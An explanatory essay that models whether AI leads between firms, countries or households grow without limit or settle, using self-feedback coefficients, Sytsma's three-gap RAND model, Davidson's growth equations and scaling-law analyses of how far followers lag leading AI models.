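# How to tell whether AI is driving a runaway gap or a stable one: what to measure and what it shows

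## What separates a runaway gap from a large but stable one

The companies that spend the most on artificial intelligence (AI) now have better models than others, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how long such leads last. Some expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, in which rivals imitate and invest until the lead wears away. Others think an AI leader may be able to keep widening its lead, because the lead brings better models and higher income, which help extend it further. Both views are consistent with the current situation, in which a few owners hold much of the chips, revenue and wealth. They differ on how a lead changes once it exists, and a short equation can state that difference exactly.

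### Firms, countries and households

AI could open a gap between firms, countries or households. The leader is the one ahead on the quantity being measured, and the followers are those behind it.

A leading AI firm may pull away because its best models help its engineers build the next ones sooner than rivals can. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this an intelligence feedback loop, and they write that economies of scale and the training data that users supply can also help a leader pull away. But the lead may erode, because rivals copy methods and because each further increase in compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) improves a model by less than the last. OpenAI's lead eroded between September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and November 2024, when sixteen AI labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.

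A country that leads in AI can spend the extra income on chips and data centers, which raise its income again. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, considers whether a leading country could reach dominance through growth alone, without aggression. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, models how an AI lead might compound. Past technological leads have mostly not led to such dominance. In a shorter essay of the same title, Sytsma points out that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both gave way to imitation and diffusion.

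The wealth gap between households grows because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. In the past, it has narrowed because more capital per worker lowered returns and raised wages, and because wars and spendthrift heirs broke up fortunes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell describes both sets of forces and expects that wages will no longer help narrow the gap once machines can do all the work.

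### The gap and its self-feedback

The gap, written g, is the natural logarithm of the leader's quantity divided by the follower's:

g = ln(leader ÷ follower)

Equality gives a gap, g, of 0, a twofold lead about 0.7, a tenfold lead 2.3 and a hundredfold lead 4.6. The quantity can be revenue, chips, household wealth or anything else with a meaningful ratio. Logarithms are convenient because the yearly change in g is the leader's growth rate minus the follower's, with both expressed as continuous rates. If a leader's revenue grows at 40% a year and a follower's at 33%, g rises by 0.07 a year. If both grow at the same rate, g stays constant even though the difference in dollars widens. For example, a firm with $200 million in revenue leads one with $100 million by $100 million. After both double, it leads by $200 million, but g is still about 0.7.

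The simplest law for how a gap changes has two terms:

rate of change of g = a + λg

The constant a is an outside advantage, which moves the gap each year by an amount that doesn't depend on the gap's size. Examples are cheap electricity at home and an export control on a rival's chips. It is negative when circumstances favor the follower. The self-feedback coefficient λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the gap grows or decays in proportion to its own size. Copying pushes λ down, since a follower further behind has more to copy. A lead pushes λ up when it helps the leader extend it. Because λ is the sum of these effects, proof that a reinforcing loop exists doesn't prove that the lead will run away. If reinforcing effects add 0.15 a year for each unit of gap and copying subtracts 0.29, λ is −0.14 and the gap decays.

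Sytsma's model links several equations of this kind. Its outside advantages fade within two years, so its stable cases end in parity, whereas a constant a allows for a lasting lead.

The sign of λ determines the regime. When λ is negative, the regime is stabilizing, and the gap settles at −a/λ. That size is zero if nobody has an outside advantage, and may be very large if the leader has a strong one. When λ is positive, the regime is runaway, and an existing gap adds to its own growth. A negative a can still close the gap, but only if the gap is below a threshold. With a = −0.05 and λ = +0.1, that threshold is 0.5, and a larger gap grows without limit. At λ = 0, the border between the regimes, the gap widens by a each year until the outside advantage ends.

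Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by the absolute value of λ gives a time in years. In a stabilizing regime, this is the half-life, the time it takes the gap to move halfway to its resting size. At λ = −0.14, it is about five years. In a runaway regime with no outside advantage, it is the time the gap takes to double, about seven years at λ = +0.1. Doubling g squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

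National incomes have converged far more slowly than that. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) estimates that income gaps close at about 1.5% a year for countries outside sub-Saharan Africa. At that rate, a gap halves in about 46 years (ln 2 / 0.015), or 53 by the paper's slightly different formula. Other gaps widened over roughly the same decades. Many sub-Saharan economies stagnated, and the median country's income rose from 3.50 times that of the country at the 10th percentile in 1980 to 5.69 times in 2019.

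### Same gap, different futures

Suppose two systems have a gap of 0.7 today. In the stable system, a = 0.098 and λ = −0.14. The outside advantage adds 0.098 a year and self-feedback removes 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.098, so the gap stays at 0.7. In the runaway system, a = 0 and λ = +0.1, which is Sytsma's value for the technology gap in his "intelligence explosion" scenario, where better AI speeds up the building of better AI. After ten years, the runaway gap is 1.9, a nearly sevenfold lead.

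Every share and every concentration index is the same in both systems today. The leader holds two-thirds of the combined total in each, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.56 in both. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one household has everything), would also be the same, because it too depends only on who holds how much.

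The gap's current growth rate can be misleading in the same way. In a levelling system with a = 0.14 and λ = −0.1, the gap is growing today by 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.07 a year, as fast as in the runaway system, but it will never pass 1.4, a fourfold lead.

| Years from now | Stable (a = 0.098, λ = −0.14) | Levelling (a = 0.14, λ = −0.1) | Runaway (a = 0, λ = +0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 0.70 (2.0 times) |
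| 1 | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 0.77 (2.15 times) | 0.77 (2.17 times) |
| 5 | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 0.98 (2.7 times) | 1.15 (3.2 times) |
| 10 | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 1.14 (3.1 times) | 1.90 (6.7 times) |
| 20 | 0.70 (2.0 times) | 1.31 (3.7 times) | 5.17 (176 times) |

After a year, the leads in the levelling and runaway systems differ by less than 1%, which is too small to detect given ordinary errors in revenue figures or chip counts. Sytsma's illustrative scenarios also follow the same path in the early years, because he gave them identical head starts, and they separate only after the head start ends.

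A stable gap can still be very large. Trammell describes an extreme case among households, in which machines do all the work and everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same share, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. Every fortune then grows at the same pace, so no gap changes, and income inequality settles at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If saving or returns differ, the effect on the gap depends on why. A family that saves more than others whatever its wealth has an outside advantage, and its lead widens by a steady amount each year. If large fortunes earn higher returns because they are large, λ itself is positive. The economist Thomas Piketty documented that pattern for American university endowments between 1980 and 2010.

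A small gap can also be a runaway one. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly drawn parameters and picked out those in which the lead was compounding. Among the ones that had not reached a hundredfold income gap after 20 years, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, a gap of about 0.26, which would look like near parity to someone who measured only income.

### Where the simple law stops holding

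λ need not stay constant as the gap changes. Sytsma notes that if followers catch up more strongly the further behind they fall, divergence that looked unlimited ends at a very large but finite gap. Catch-up can also weaken with distance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on the developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives conditions under which a trailing developer catches up. The main one is that it can still improve at a rate related to the size of its gap. A developer so far behind that extra investment barely helps may no longer meet that condition, and a λ that was negative at a twofold lead could be zero or positive at a twentyfold one. An estimate of λ is only good for the range of gaps, and the years, that produced it.

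Each quantity also has its own λ. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even firms that scale exponentially faster than others end up with little advantage in capability. If they are right, the gap in compute can run away while the gap in capability closes. Sytsma's essay discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose R1 model seemed in January 2025 to match American models at a fraction of the cost. He argues that closing a gap in capability does not necessarily close the gap in deployment, the extent to which AI is in productive use, and certainly does not close the gap in infrastructure. A claim that "the AI gap" is closing or widening therefore means little unless it specifies the quantity.

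### Level indicators and feedback indicators

Level indicators, such as market shares, Gini coefficients and the leader's share of the world's AI chips, measure how unequal things are now. Feedback indicators measure how a gap responds to its own size. Examples include how much faster research goes at a firm whose internal models are better than its rivals', and how much the return on a fortune rises with its size. A feedback indicator would differ between two worlds with the same gap today but opposite signs of λ, while a level indicator would not.

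Market share can't distinguish a runaway gap from a stable one, as the stable and runaway systems show, and neither can an uneven starting position. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long narrowing of the gap between countries, partly because they enter the transition from different positions. That may turn out to be right, but the starting positions determine only the size of g.

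Some figures that sound like evidence of feedback only measure the level of a gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That average is possible whether λ is positive or negative. It would be more useful to observe whether the lag shrinks back toward four months or keeps growing after a leader jumps further ahead than usual.

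The fact that sixteen labs passed the original GPT-4 shows little by itself, because any follower that keeps growing will pass the leader's old position, even in a runaway regime. If the follower in the runaway system doubles its quantity every year, it reaches the leader's current position in only one year. Korinek and Vipra's better evidence is that the current best model's lead had become small. In November 2024, users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. A lead that shrinks while outside conditions are neutral, or favor the leader, does imply a negative λ. But conditions may not have been neutral, since the runner-up, Google DeepMind, had the resources of Google's parent company behind it. The inference also covers only 2023 and 2024, when AI models were just starting to play a significant part in the programming work through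 which an intelligence feedback loop would run.

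## Set out a model and find which parameters decide the outcome

Nobody can observe the self-feedback coefficient λ directly, because it combines the effects of copying, learning from use and reinvestment, which each leave different evidence. Sytsma's RAND model separates these processes. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or alliances, and it assumes AI that can do any job a person can. Its equations can be used to work out which combinations of these processes produce a runaway gap, and so which processes are most worth measuring.

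### Three linked gaps

The model follows three gaps, each a logarithm like g. The technology gap, T, compares how much a unit of labor produces, whether a person or a machine supplies it. The deployment gap, D, compares how far AI has enlarged the workforce. If each AI agent is as productive as a person, a country that runs three agents per worker effectively quadruples its workforce, and one that runs one agent per worker doubles it. D is then ln 2, or about 0.7. The hardware gap, H, compares the chips, data centers and power available to run AI.

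The three gaps change as follows:

rate of change of T = φ + λx T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

rate of change of D = ξ + ρ T + λz D − τ × (D − H, whenever D is larger than H)

rate of change of H = ψ + μ Y + λh H

Y is the income gap. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is productive, Y equals T + D, or T + H when hardware limits deployment. The parameters φ, ξ and ψ are outside advantages, like a in the one-equation law, but they fade after three months to two years. The other seven parameters are yearly rates that describe how each gap responds to itself and to the others.

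| Parameter | What it measures | Range in Sytsma's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap grows or decays by itself: negative if copying dominates, positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement enough | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap decays, as the leader's market saturates and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap decays, as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
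| β | How much a deployment lead widens the technology gap, because use produces data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology lead widens the deployment gap, because better AI is worth using in more places | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income lead widens the hardware gap, because richer blocs can build more | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

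The τ term represents binding hardware, when a lack of chips, data centers or power limits how much AI can be used. It switches on when the deployment lead, D, exceeds the hardware lead, H. This test is crude because it compares two gaps and ignores absolute amounts. If both blocs have the same amount of hardware, and far more than they need, H is zero and any deployment lead counts as limited by hardware. Direct signs of shortage are therefore better evidence that hardware is binding than a comparison of the two leads.

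### When a lead feeds itself

Suppose the outside advantages have ended and hardware is plentiful. A technology gap T adds ρT a year to the deployment gap, which meanwhile decays at a rate set by λz. Deployment therefore tends toward a gap of ρT/|λz|, where the vertical bars mean the size of λz without its minus sign. A deployment gap of that size adds βρT/|λz| a year to the technology gap. Together with the technology gap's own feedback, the total effect per unit of T is

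λx + βρ/|λz|

If this is positive, the lead runs away. When λx is negative, the condition is the same as βρ > λxλz, the threshold Sytsma derives. The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to deployment and back, which he calls the development flywheel. The right side is the product of the two decay rates that work against it.

A positive λx makes the total positive whatever the other values are. Sytsma also lists a second condition for instability, which is that λx exceeds the size of λz. Any system that meets this condition also meets the first, so λx only has to be above zero for the system to be unstable.

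With binding hardware, the loop runs through income. The technology gap raises income, income pays for hardware, and more hardware lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. The hardware gap tends toward μT/(|λh| − μ), provided that μ is smaller than |λh|. The lead runs away if

λx + βμ/(|λh| − μ) > 0

which, for negative λx, is the same as βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Both thresholds depend on λx and β. ρ and λz matter only when hardware is plentiful, and μ and λh matter only when it is the binding constraint. τ affects how closely deployment follows hardware but never decides the regime, because it can only add to the decay. The speed at which ordinary capital adjusts doesn't decide the regime either. Slower adjustment makes income gaps take longer to open but leaves both thresholds unchanged.

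### One set of values, two regimes

Sytsma gives sets of example values for different views of how AI might develop. In the set he calls the "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

With binding hardware, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the system is below the threshold. Any starting combination of technology and hardware gaps is the sum of two components that decay at different rates. The faster one halves in three years. The slower one decays at 0.022 a year, so it takes about 32 years to halve, and almost two-thirds of it remains after 20 years. Someone who watched this system for a decade could easily conclude that the lead was permanent.

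With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, well above λxλz, which is 0.0225. The gaps now grow together at 0.133 a year and double in about five years, even though nothing about copying, learning or investment has changed. The regime depends on whether there are enough chips, which seems to suggest that ending the chip shortage would set off a runaway gap.

But this plentiful phase wouldn't last unless chips arrived from a source outside the model. In the growing combination, the deployment gap is 1.4 times the technology gap, while the leader's reinvestment supports a hardware gap of only 0.4 times the technology gap. The leader soon needs more hardware for deployment than it has, and the shortage returns.

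The table gives the growth or decay of the dominant component for all four sets of values, calculated for fast-moving capital.

| Sytsma's example | Plentiful hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (all λs −0.25, β 0.05, ρ 0.1, μ 0.01) | halves in 3.9 years | halves in 3.1 years |
| Stable gap (all λs −0.15, β 0.2, ρ 0.4, μ 0.05) | doubles in 5.2 years | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel (all λs −0.2, β 0.9, ρ 0.9, μ 0.1) | doubles in 1.0 year | doubles in 4.5 years |
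| Intelligence explosion (λx +0.1, λz and λh −0.1, β 0.1, ρ 0.1, μ 0.15) | doubles in 4.9 years | doubles in 3.5 years |

The intelligence explosion is faster when hardware is the limiting factor because its μ, 0.15, is larger than the decay rate of the hardware gap, so a hardware lead raises income, which increases the lead further. That μ is higher than any value Sytsma uses in his simulations.

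The stable gap is close to the border. With binding hardware, it becomes a runaway gap if β rises from 0.2 to more than 0.3, if μ rises from 0.05 to more than 0.064, or if λx weakens from −0.15 past −0.10. Sytsma reports that changing key parameters by 20% left the type of outcome after 20 years the same in nearly every case, but this is compatible with a change of regime. If β and μ are both 20% higher and λx is 20% weaker, the decay of 0.022 a year becomes growth of 0.016. At that rate the gap takes 43 years to double, so it would not look dramatically different within 20. Nobody currently knows β, μ and λx to within the roughly 10 or 20% needed to establish the sign of λ in a case like this.

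### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The runs covered four lengths of head start, from 3 to 24 months, each with either fast or slow capital. In each of these eight groups, 20% to 24% of the runs were stable. The length of the head start made almost no difference to this share, which is expected because the thresholds don't include outside advantages.

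The head start did affect how large the runaway gaps became. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. This happened in 39% of runs with a 3-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% of runs with a 24-month head start and fast capital. Another 16% to 38% of runs, depending on the group, were in the runaway regime but had not reached the 100-fold mark, and their income ratio averaged only 1.3.

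Across all groups, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 (96%) of them had a positive λx. In 80 of the other 82, the leader got there by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two got there through the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into hardware limits first. In Sytsma's shorter essay, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with a positive λx, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one. He also finds that late action by the follower rarely works when λx is positive.

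### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they don't mean there is a 50% chance of a 100-fold gap. He drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive before the simulation began, and every positive draw was certain to be a runaway case. If he had set the top of the range at 0.10, the value in his own intelligence explosion example, only 25% would have been positive.

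Almost all of the disagreement about the headline figure comes from λx, so the results are more informative when split by its sign. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, or roughly 78%. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that λx is positive, and accepts the other ranges, should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases.

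The ranges for β and ρ also push the results toward divergence. Sytsma says there is no evidence from which to estimate them, and lets each vary from 0 to 1. Their product then averages 0.25, while λxλz can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. These ranges imply that only about 14% of the draws with a negative λx would be stable if hardware were plentiful. A little more than half would be stable with binding hardware, which is roughly enough to account for the fifth of all runs that were stable. That fifth therefore depends heavily on hardware limits, and the flywheel would look much weaker if β and ρ were closer to 0.1 than to 0.5.

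### Growth rates mistaken for feedback

The upper end of the range for λx, 0.5, has a more basic problem. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles AI's effective compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automating AI research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of the progress counts toward the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

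The 0.53 is how much the technology gap grows in a year, and Sytsma describes it as a growth rate of the gap. But λx is the gap's growth per unit of its size. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, a lead of about 2.7 times. If the gap is 0.25, growth of 0.53 a year implies a λx of 2.1. If the leader gets the same growth whatever the size of the gap, the 0.53 belongs in φ, the outside advantage, and isn't evidence about λx. In that case, the first bloc to automate its research might gain 0.53 a year while it is the only one, then lose that advantage once its rival automates too. The calculation supports a large temporary head start at least as well as it supports a λx of 0.5.

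The range for μ has a similar problem with units. Sytsma bases it on the share of national output that a country might spend on AI infrastructure, from 0.3% to a wartime 10%, but hardware growth depends on how much a bloc spends relative to the hardware it already has. If both blocs spend the same share of their income, the hardware gap moves toward the income gap at a yearly rate equal to investment divided by the existing stock. For a stock that doubles every year, that rate is at least 0.7. In the model's terms, μ would be 0.7 and λh would be −0.7, or lower if the follower has other ways to catch up.

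That correction makes it much easier for hardware to drive a runaway gap. If the follower has no other way to catch up, λh + μ is zero, and any learning from deployment produces a runaway gap. Even if other catch-up closes the hardware gap by 0.15 a year, the remaining "stable gap" values give a βμ of 0.14, above the threshold of 0.0225. This happens because income in this model rises one for one with the AI in use, so a bloc with better technology can always expand its hardware faster.

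The loop is weaker while people still do most of the work. In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption that AI can replace people perfectly. Adding 1% more AI agents then raises effective labor by less than 1%, and by almost nothing when AI is a small part of the workforce. So the same hardware lead could be harmless now and self-reinforcing later, when AI does more of the work.

### Copying, and what λx is made of

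At the other end of its range, λx is −0.30, a half-life of 2.3 years. Sytsma bases this on the rate at which ordinary research and development loses its value, which economists usually assume is 15% a year. Copying in AI could be much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, or about 1.28 a year as a continuous rate.

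Gan assumed this rate rather than measuring it. He set it so that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, an assumption he took from a published scenario. His gap is also a difference on a capability index, not a log ratio. But the comparison shows how much depends on the range. If λx were −1.28, the "stable gap" example would be stable even with plentiful hardware, since λxλz would be 0.19 and βρ only 0.08. Sytsma's simulations contain no such cases.

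λx also combines two effects that are worth separating. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, better AI raises research productivity, while each further advance becomes harder to find. Progress is self-amplifying when the first effect outweighs the second. This resembles the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where 1% more accumulated ideas must raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%. Burtsev then extends his model to several labs, each of which gains from its own improvements and from those of the others.

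For two identical labs and no delays, his equations give two results:

growth of the shared level = pace × (own gain + transferred gain − hardening)

growth of the gap = pace × (own gain − transferred gain − hardening)

Each bracket is a rate per unit, so the second is this model's version of λx, and hardening is the rate at which progress gets harder. Transferred gain is added in the first line and subtracted in the second. If own gain is 0.7, transferred gain is 0.5 and hardening is 1, the first bracket is +0.2 and the second is −0.8. AI progress as a whole is then self-reinforcing, but the gap between the two labs closes. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is therefore not enough to show that λx is positive, because its sign also depends on how much of the benefit stays inside the lab that produced it.

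Fast progress isn't evidence of a runaway gap. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or more researchers speed up progress without affecting whether it is self-amplifying. In the equation for the gap, a faster pace changes how quickly the gap grows or closes, but not which of the two happens.

### Gaps that stop growing

The λs in Sytsma's model are constants, so a runaway gap never stops growing. In a footnote, he discusses stronger catch-up, which makes the gap finite. Suppose λ is 0.10 when the gap is very small and falls by 0.02 for each unit the gap grows. The gap then stops growing at 5, a 148-fold lead. If λ falls by 0.10 per unit instead, the gap stops at 1, less than a threefold lead. A test near parity would classify both systems as runaway. Distinguishing them requires estimating λ at several gap sizes to see how quickly it declines.

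### When growth itself speeds up

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson gets to a runaway gap by a shorter route. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labor, and that labor produces more output. Growth then becomes faster and faster, and a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth by much.) He illustrates this with an equation in which every country's output, Q, follows the same law:

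Q(t) = Q₀ / (1 − kQ₀t)

This means a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so the gap between two countries grows at k times the difference in their outputs. For small gaps, λ equals the follower's growth rate. At growth of 3% a year, λ is 0.03 and a small gap takes 23 years to double. If economies were doubling every year, λ would be about 0.7 and a small gap would also double every year.

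For example, take a leader with twice the follower's output, and suppose that the follower is growing at 3% and the leader at 6%. After 10 years the leader's output is 3.5 times the follower's, and after 15 years it is 11 times. In all this time, the follower stays exactly 16.7 years behind. It reaches each level of output 16.7 years after the leader did, but the leader covers more and more ground in that time. (The equation reaches infinity in finite time, so it can only describe a limited period.)

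Davidson adds that countries that trade grow as a unit, so the leader has to have more than half of world output or belong to a bloc that does. The United States has about a quarter, and he estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so if a leader cut off trade, its output would fall at first, perhaps threefold. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that because it would recover quickly at such growth rates, and it could also separate from other economies gradually.

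The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, because other countries can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's AI and take apart its chips and robots. He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AI supplies cognitive work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block profitable sales. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to restrict diffusion.

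Adding copying to his equation makes the disagreement more precise. If copying closes a fraction c of the gap each year, then for small gaps

λ = the follower's own growth rate, without copying − c

With c at 0.14, a gap closes if growth is below 14% a year and runs away if growth is above that. The outcome therefore depends on whether copying would speed up along with everything else.

The rate of copying, c, might not rise along with growth. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world even if AI progress is gradual. In his follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that he had expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI technology. A company could then hoard its ideas during a few years of very rapid progress, and rivals would have little time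 to steal them. I think this argument is strongest if only the leader has advanced AI. If followers have AI that is nearly as good, or can rent the leader's, they can use it to copy faster too, and c would rise along with growth.

Kokotajlo wrote the follow-up mainly to correct an error in the original argument, where he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many unshared ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. If each project hoards all its ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays fixed, like two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway a few seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead in time shrinks a lot. He still thought the slower pace of spying would help the leader, but was unsure whether it could outweigh this effect.

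If a leader and a follower move along the same path, the gap between them equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average growth rate over that lag. A constant lag therefore means a constant gap under steady exponential growth, but a widening gap if growth is speeding up, as in Davidson's equation. A six-month lag is a gap of 0.015 when the leader grows at 3% a year, and 0.35 when it doubles every year. Interpreting a measured lag therefore requires knowing the speed of progress.

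Davidson also considers whether a leader might claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space, of which the Earth receives less than a billionth. If countries claimed these in proportion to their output, the gap wouldn't grow, but a temporary lead could become permanent. He also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would have to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital owned by everyone else while it still had a monopoly on the best AI. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, but later added that it seemed more plausible if AI software had already improved very rapidly.

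### What to measure

Sytsma suggests monitoring the speed of deployment, reinvestment in hardware and learning from use. λx should come before all of these, because its sign alone is enough to create a runaway regime and it accounts for most of the extreme outcomes in his simulations. β comes next, since it appears in both thresholds. How much ρ and μ matter depends on whether hardware is a binding constraint, so that has to be checked before either of them.

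| Parameter | Something observable | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| λx, the part due to copying | Whether followers close the distance faster after the leader makes an unusually large jump | A constant lag can hide a growing gap when progress speeds up |
| λx, the part due to AI-assisted research | Whether a lab's research speeds up relative to its rivals' when its internal models are further ahead | Acceleration that all labs share |
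| λz | How fast differences in AI use between firms or countries close, at similar levels of capability | The speed at which one country adopts AI, which isn't the speed at which a gap closes |
| λh | Whether a leader's share of computing power falls back after a surge in building | Export controls and subsidies, which are outside advantages |
| β | How much more a model improves when its developer has more users, with compute and research staff held equal | Popular products often belong to labs that also have more compute |
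| ρ | How much usage moves to a developer when its model takes the lead | Price cuts and bundling with other products |
| μ | How much a rise in AI income increases investment, relative to the hardware already in place | Spending financed by debt or by a parent company |
| τ, and whether hardware binds | Waiting times for chips and power, usage limits, and rental prices for compute | A large hardware lead, which doesn't by itself show a shortage |
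| φ, ξ and ψ | The start and end dates of export controls, subsidies and exclusive contracts | A temporary advantage looks like positive feedback until it ends |
| Davidson's k | Whether larger economies grow faster because of their size, once AI does much of the work | Catch-up growth in poorer countries |
| c, in the copying version of Davidson's equation | How long rivals take to reproduce a new product or method, compared with how fast the frontier moves | Copying that becomes faster in months but slower relative to progress |

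## Measure how far followers lag behind the leading AI models

The copying part of λx is the easiest to observe, because developers release their models on known dates and outsiders test them. Anyone can look up when a leader first reached some level of capability and when a follower did. Choosing a scale for measuring the gap is harder, because the same models can show a gap that must eventually close on one scale but can widen forever on another.

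### A gap that closes and widens at once

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader whose spending keeps growing with a follower on a fixed budget. They measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls with training compute, C, according to a power law:

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is a floor on the loss that no model can get below, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the returns diminish. With their α of 0.155, halving the loss above this floor takes almost 90 times as much compute.

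Both developers benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of compute worth 2.8 times as much. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on an unchanged budget. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start from C₀, then after t years

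gap in loss = A × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − (14^t × C₀)^(−α)]

The gap rises at first because the leader improves faster, then falls because the leader has little excess loss left to remove. It peaks at

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (α × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

An older estimate of α, 0.057, puts the peak at about nine years. The table follows the main case for a decade.

| Years | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Difference in excess loss, as a share of the starting level | Follower's excess loss ÷ leader's |
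|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 14% | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 24% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 19% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 10% | 7.2 |

The difference in loss between the follower and the leader shrinks after the peak, consistent with the paper's title, but the ratio keeps growing. Once errors are rare, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its excess loss, so after ten years the follower makes about seven times as many mistakes as the leader, although both make few.

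The data on real models are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) had moved much closer to the best models at any price. When they grouped models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen. They limit their prediction to models that learn from a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from machine-generated data.

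### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that shares three authors with the earlier one, work out which scores converge. They suppose that one developer's effective compute grows s-fold a year and another's r-fold, with s larger than r and both above 1. If P(C) is the score that a model with compute C gets, the two developers converge on that score when

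P(s^t × C₀) − P(r^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every such s and r. Any score with an upper limit passes this test, because both developers approach the same limit. An unbounded score passes only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof assumes that the score's growth is reasonably smooth.)

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C. Squaring a model's compute, say from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰, adds only 0.69 to log log C. In the example with the fixed-budget follower, the gap in log C widens by 1.27 every year, while the gap in log log C settles at 0.66. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that general capability, inferred from many benchmarks together, rises in proportion to log C. On such a scale, a developer whose compute grows at a higher exponential rate pulls ahead without limit.

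They illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish at an acceptable failure rate. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps and that one mistake ruins it. An agent that errs on a fraction ε of steps finishes a chain of n steps with probability q when

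n ≈ −ln q ÷ ε

If a follower's agent errs on 1% of steps and a leader's errs on 0.1%, their accuracy per step is 99% and 99.9%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. But the follower's agent has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, while the leader's has the same chance on a task of 693. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy shrinks to 0.09 points, but the leader's agent can still handle tasks ten times as long, now 6,931 steps against 693.

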